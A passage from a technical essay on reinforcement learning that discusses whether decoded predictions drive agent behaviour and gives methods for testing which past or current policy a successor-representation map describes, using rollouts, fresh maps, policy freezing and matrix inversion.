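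Yau and colleagues warn that wrongly attributing an intention to an agent could lead people to make harmful changes to it or hold the wrong party accountable after an accident.

### Does the decoded future drive the choice?

A blended map can help explain an agent's behavior even when its forecasts are wrong. Someone who knew only what the safe-exit agent would do at the fork would expect it to take the route. The outdated value of 0.3 explains why it does not, and an observer who used a corrected map instead would lose that explanation. The same is true of any agent that chooses its actions with the map, but researchers have to show that the agent does so. Recent studies of neural networks suggest that finding a prediction inside an agent is not enough to show that the agent uses it.

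Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the prediction does drive behaviour. They studied a Sokoban agent that has no explicit model of its environment. Simple classifiers called linear probes could predict, from the agent's internal activity, how it would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. The researchers then altered this activity so that the agent represented a longer route than usual. The agent followed that route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. When they redirected a box instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

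Bush and colleagues trained their probes on episodes played by the finished agent, so the labels described its current policy. Unlike an SR learned from a replay buffer, the probes had no examples from earlier policies.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that language models contained information about a coming rhyme that mostly did not drive their output. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and tried to predict the final word of the second line from the activity at the line break. This worked in the largest models they tested from three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples (with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, since there were only five pairs of prompts). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched and kept relying on the last word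 of the first line.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map and a plan in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated a grid towards a goal. The map they decoded describes the grid's present layout, not future visits, but they ask whether an apparently bad move makes sense given what the agent represents, which is also a question about the safe exit. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

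That figure is suggestive, but overall the decoded grid did not fit the agent's moves better than the real grid did. About 83% of moves were optimal on the decoded grid and 87% on the real one. The decoded grid did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, though this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

The decoded plans were short. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time. Predicting all of the next five actions correctly succeeded at most 7% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. In preliminary tests, altering a single layer at the positions where the probes read the activity did not change the agent's moves, so the researchers leave open whether the agent uses the information the probes found.

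An agent can also state its forecast explicitly. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent writes a prediction of the outcome before each action, such as whether a test will fail, and a program checks it against the result. Training rewards accurate forecasts and good actions through separate terms. The forecast comes before the action and can influence it, but it follows the agent's reasoning, which may already have settled the choice. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that the agent acted on it.

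*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) tests whether internal activity predicts more than a record of behaviour does. In flies walking on a ball, past behaviour alone predicted the direction of the next turn with 60.5% accuracy, so predictions from brain activity must be more accurate than that to show that the activity contains additional information. An SR learned by plain replay could not outperform a predictor that made full use of the same buffer, because it learns only from the stored transitions.

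## Testing which policy a map describes

Researchers can narrow down which policy a map describes by comparing the map with runs of the current policy, training a fresh map, freezing the policy while training continues, or recovering the transition probabilities that the map implies. These tests follow from the SR's definition and update rules. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses a version of the first test, and *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for recovering transitions.

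### Running the current policy

The researcher places the agent in a state s, switches off learning and lets it follow its current policy. If the map describes that policy, the discounted visits to each state, averaged over many runs, should match row s of the map. The starting states should include some that the agent now rarely enters, because old policies have the most influence on those rows.

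In the junction example, where the old policy went S-A-M-C and the current one goes S-B-M-D, running the current policy from A gives 0.81 expected visits to D. The step-level blend predicts 0.405 and the trajectory-level blend predicts 0. Runs from S also show that the map is out of date, but they can't distinguish the two blends, which give the same predictions from S.

Stopping each run after T steps omits a share γ^T of the discounted visits, so keeping that share to at most 1% takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) rescales the truncated sum to the correct total, but this cannot recover later visits to states the agent had not yet reached. The counts also vary by chance. In 100 runs from the fork, a policy that goes left with probability 0.1 will turn left about ten times, give or take three. This is enough to rule out a map that implies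 a probability of 0.74, but separating 0.1 from 0.15 by two standard errors takes about 150 runs.

*Temporal Difference Flows* ran fixed policies for 1,000 steps from 64 starting states and compared the states they visited with samples from learned maps. All the starting states came from the environment's usual starting distribution, so the comparison gives little evidence about states the policies avoid.

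Its results also show why a mismatch is not enough to blame old policies. The maps took their next actions from the fixed policy, so the behaviour that had filled the dataset should not have affected their predictions. Even so, the average error in the maze tasks ranged from 0.021 to 0.410, depending on the type of network and training method. (The measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of samples into the other.)

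A coarse description of states can also cause a mismatch. In a pole-balancing task, Yau and colleagues found that the belief map spread its predictions over more states than the simulated run visited. They suggest this happened because the agent saw only rounded measurements, while the simulation always started from the same exact position.

### Training a fresh map

Researchers can separate the effects of training history from those of the design by training new maps with the same update rule, size and number of updates, using only data from the current policy. If the new maps match the agent's runs and the original does not, the original's training history probably caused the mismatch. If the new maps are as wrong as the original, the cause is more likely to be the design, the update rule or a lack of data. For example, a greedy map will disagree with the runs of an agent that explores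 10% of the time, even if the map is trained only on data from the current policy.

Several random seeds are necessary because two training runs on the same kind of data can give different maps. If the original differed from n fresh maps only by chance, it would have the largest error with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is 25% with three fresh maps and 5% with 19.

Training another set of fresh maps on the agent's old buffer can show whether the stored data alone explain the error. If these maps match the runs, the stored data are probably not the cause, and the original map may not have finished learning from them.

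The test can mislead if the fresh data are too narrow. An agent that starts only from the usual states will not collect data from a room it has abandoned, so the fresh map will have no reliable row for that room either. Shrinking the buffer to keep only recent data also changes the training. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) tried eight buffer sizes from 500 to 250,000 transitions, and in one setting agents with buffers of 500 and 1,000 did worst. Running the current policy until it fills a buffer of the original size is safer.

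### Freezing the policy

In this test, the agent keeps collecting data and updating its map, but its policy stays fixed. If the agent computes its actions from the map, the researcher has to save a copy of the action probabilities and have the agent act from that copy, because each map update could otherwise change the policy. The way the map then changes can suggest what caused the mismatch.

| Cause of the mismatch | Expected change after freezing, under plain one-step updates |
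|---|---|
| Slow updates, no buffer | Rows approach the current policy with each visit, and rows further from the change take longer |
| First-in, first-out buffer of N transitions | The map changes until new data have filled the buffer, then soon settles |
| Random sample of the whole history | The map keeps changing, more and more slowly |
| Abandoned state with no stored transitions | The state's row in a table does not change |
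| Design of a neural network | Predictions may fluctuate without approaching the runs |

Emptying the buffer when the policy freezes helps separate the first two causes. If the map changes quickly with an empty buffer but slowly with the old one, the stored data are slowing the change.

A map can stop changing and still be wrong. Its learning rate may have shrunk almost to zero, or it may have converged to the map of a different policy, as greedy maps and maps of a fixed random walk do. Change is also weak evidence by itself, because a network's predictions can drift under a constant policy. The fresh maps from the previous test show how much drift to expect.

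### Recovering the transitions

For a table, the map itself contains more information than its predicted totals suggest. Since M^-1 = I − γP, the implied transition matrix is

P = (I − M^-1)/γ.

Applying this to the two blends in the junction example gives the following probabilities.

| From | Step-level blend | Trajectory-level blend |
|---|---|---|
| S | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| A | junction 1 | junction 1, C 0.45, D −0.45 |
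| B | junction 1 | junction 1, C −0.45, D 0.45 |
| Junction | C 0.5, D 0.5 | C 0.5, D 0.5 |

The step-level blend gives valid probabilities, but the trajectory-level blend gives a probability of −0.45 for going from A to D, so no single Markov policy has this map. Its positive value for going from A to C is also impossible in this environment, because A leads only to the junction.

A map that yields valid probabilities can still be a trajectory-level blend. In the stay-or-leave example, the average of the two SRs was also the SR of a single policy, which the agent may never have followed.

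Negative probabilities can also appear when the rows of a step-level map are still converging. After 22 runs through the corridor that leads to the fork, the fork's row implied a left turn with probability 0.18, while the row for the cell before it still implied 0.37. Inverting this map gives a probability of about 0.17 for jumping from that cell directly into the left arm and −0.17 for jumping into the right one. These values go to zero as the rows converge, which the researcher can check by freezing the policy.

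Small errors in M can become large errors in P. If the absolute errors in each row of M add up to at most ε, those in each row of P add up to at most

(1 + γ)²ε / (γ[1 − (1 + γ)ε]),

as long as (1 + γ)ε is below 1. For ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.22, at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. However, 0.05 is 0.5% of a row's total in the first case and only 0.05% in the second, so a map that looks far into the future has to be much more precise.

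Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study the reverse problem of recovering an environment's dynamics from an agent's values when its policy is known. They prove a bound of 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for one policy and a separate goal in each state. The bound above approaches theirs as γ approaches 1. If their method is applied to values that come from a blend of policies, but the researcher supplies the current policy, the mismatch causes errors in the recovered dynamics.

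The formula also depends on how the map counts visits. If the map N starts counting from the next state, as in Lawson and colleagues, the researcher should first convert it to M = I + γN. N itself may have no inverse. In the three-state corridor, for example, "always right" sends both B and C to C, which gives N two identical rows. If the map's rows are normalised to sum to 1, the researcher also has to divide the map by 1 − γ before converting or inverting it.

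### From transitions to actions

If the dynamics are known, the researcher can look for action probabilities that reproduce each recovered row. At the fork, the blended map has 6.66 expected visits to the left arm. Dividing by γ/(1 − γ) = 9 gives a left-turn probability of 0.74, the same as the buffer policy's. The solution is unique only if the actions have distinguishable effects. If two buttons open the same door, the researcher can work out from the map how often the agent uses that door but not which button it presses. Similarly, an action that leads to either arm at random can't be distinguished from an even mix of left and right turns.

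A map over state-action pairs can reveal the policy even if the dynamics are unknown. Inverting the map gives the probability of each next pair (s',a') after (s,a). Each action's share of the total probability for s' is the probability that the policy chooses it there. These shares should be the same whichever pair came before, but they may differ if the agent learned the map from its recorded next actions. In the junction example, every recovered probability is valid, but the agent always chooses C after arriving from A and D after arriving from B.

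### Estimating the shares of past policies

If the researcher has saved copies of the agent's past policies, a settled step-level map can show how much each one contributes. With P_i as the transition matrix of saved policy i, the researcher looks for weights that satisfy

P(s,·) = Σ_i a_i(s) P_i(s,·), with a_i(s) ≥ 0 and Σ_i a_i(s) = 1.

The weights have to vary by state. In the two-room example, the old policy's share was 90% in one room and 10% in the other, so no single share for the whole map would fit both rooms.

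Fitting the SRs directly can give the wrong shares for a step-level blend. For example, an even mix of "stay" and "leave" has an SR of 1.82. Fitting this value as a weighted average of the separate SRs, 10 and 1, gives "stay" a share of only 9%. Recovering the transitions first gives the correct 50%. For a trajectory-level blend, the researcher should fit each row of M to the same row of the past policies' SRs.

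Similar policies are hard to separate. If two policies turn left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an error of 0.04 in the recovered probability changes the estimated share by 5 percentage points. If their probabilities differ by only 0.05, the same error changes it by 80 points. With many saved policies, different mixtures can also produce the same probability. For example, if there are two actions and three saved policies that turn left with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a recovered probability of 0.5 could come entirely from the middle policy or equally from the other two.

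Combining states can help. Under uniform replay, each policy's weight in a state is proportional to w_i d_i(s), where w_i is its share of the stored episodes and d_i(s) its average number of undiscounted visits to s per episode. Running the saved policies gives d_i(s), which leaves one unknown w_i per policy for the whole map. These unknowns satisfy

Σ_i w_i d_i(s) [π_i(a|s) − μ(a|s)] = 0

for every state and action. This works only if the buffer holds whole episodes and the saved copies represent the policies between them well. Under prioritised replay, the estimates measure influence on the map rather than shares of the buffer. At the fork, prioritised replay with α = 0.6 lowered the implied left-turn probability to 0.66, which would put the old policy's share at 70% instead of 80%.

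### Successor features and neural networks

Successor features usually combine many states into a few numbers, so there is no full table to invert. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that the exact map over state-action pairs has full rank, so none of its rows is a combination of the others. If a network builds the map from vectors of length d, the map's rank is at most d. When d is smaller than the number of pairs, this map has no inverse and cannot equal the exact one.

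Some models do contain a smaller matrix that can be inverted. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes one that predicts successor features by multiplying the current features by a matrix. The transitions recovered from such a matrix are between features and depend on how often the agent visited the states that share a feature. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and one feature covers states 1 and 2. If every run starts in state 1, the agent appears to leave the merged state with probability 0.5. If half the runs start in state 2, that probability becomes 2/3, although the agent never had a choice of action.

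Known dynamics make it possible to recover some policies without an inverse. For a single Markov policy, successor features satisfy

ψ(s) − φ(s) = γ Σ_a π(a|s) E[ψ(s')|s,a].

Each feature gives one equation for the action probabilities in s, so d features can often determine the probabilities of up to d + 1 actions. At the fork, one feature that marks the left arm is enough to recover 0.74, but a feature with the same value in both arms would not help recover it.

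Results on the reverse problem suggest that inexact networks can still be informative. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm on four goals and recovered its dynamics with a normalised error of 0.00012, although the error in its values was 0.57. But the arm's movements were deterministic, so the method only had to find one next state for each action, whereas a blended policy is a set of probabilities. When there are too few goals to determine the dynamics, the recovered dynamics also depend on the initial guess and can contain negative probabilities. In that case, negative probabilities would not be evidence of a trajectory-level blend.

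Another check needs neither an inverse nor known dynamics. If a map belongs to one Markov policy, no state can follow the highest-valued state s and be worth more than its value V*, so V* ≤ w(s) + γV*. The reward w(s) must then be at least (1 − γ)V*. The researcher can try many sets of rewards and look for violations. This check is closely related to the complete maximum principle, a classical criterion. Dellacherie, Martínez and San Martín (2020) use it in *Inverse M-matrix, a new characterization* to identify matrices whose inverses have the right pattern of signs.

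The trajectory-level blend from the junction example fails this check. With rewards of −0.5 in A, 1 at the junction, 1 in C, −3 in D and 0 elsewhere, it gives A a value of 1.21, the highest of any state. Yet A has a negative reward and leads only to the junction, whose value under the same map is 0.1. For successor features, the researcher can use any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. A small violation may still come from network error, and a map that passes may be a blend whose inconsistencies the features do not capture.

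### Training details to record

The tests are much easier to interpret if the developers kept a record of the training.

| Detail | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Update rule, including the source of the next action and the number of recorded steps | Whether to expect a step-level blend, a trajectory-level blend or a chosen policy |
| Discount factor and counting convention | How to compare the map with runs and invert it |
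| Buffer size and deletion rule | Which past policies can still affect the updates |
| Sampling rule, with priorities and corrections | How much weight each stored transition gets |
| Learning rate and updates per step | How closely the map follows the buffer |
| Saved policies, with exploration settings and the dates they were in use | Which past behaviour the map may contain |

The age of the data used in learning updates depends on both the buffer size and the number of updates per step, which Fedus and colleagues call the replay ratio.

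The replay buffer's size may also vary during training. *RLx2* (2022) describes an agent that regularly compares its current policy with the policy that generated its oldest transitions, and deletes those transitions if the two differ too much. This agent's maximum buffer size would overstate how much old data the map learned from.

In *Headroom-Drift Replay*, even some of the newest data failed the drift test because they were too far from the current policy. Instead of relying on age, developers can label each stored transition with the policy that produced it. For a one-step map learned by uniform replay from a fixed buffer, counting these labels in each state gives each policy's share of the mixture.
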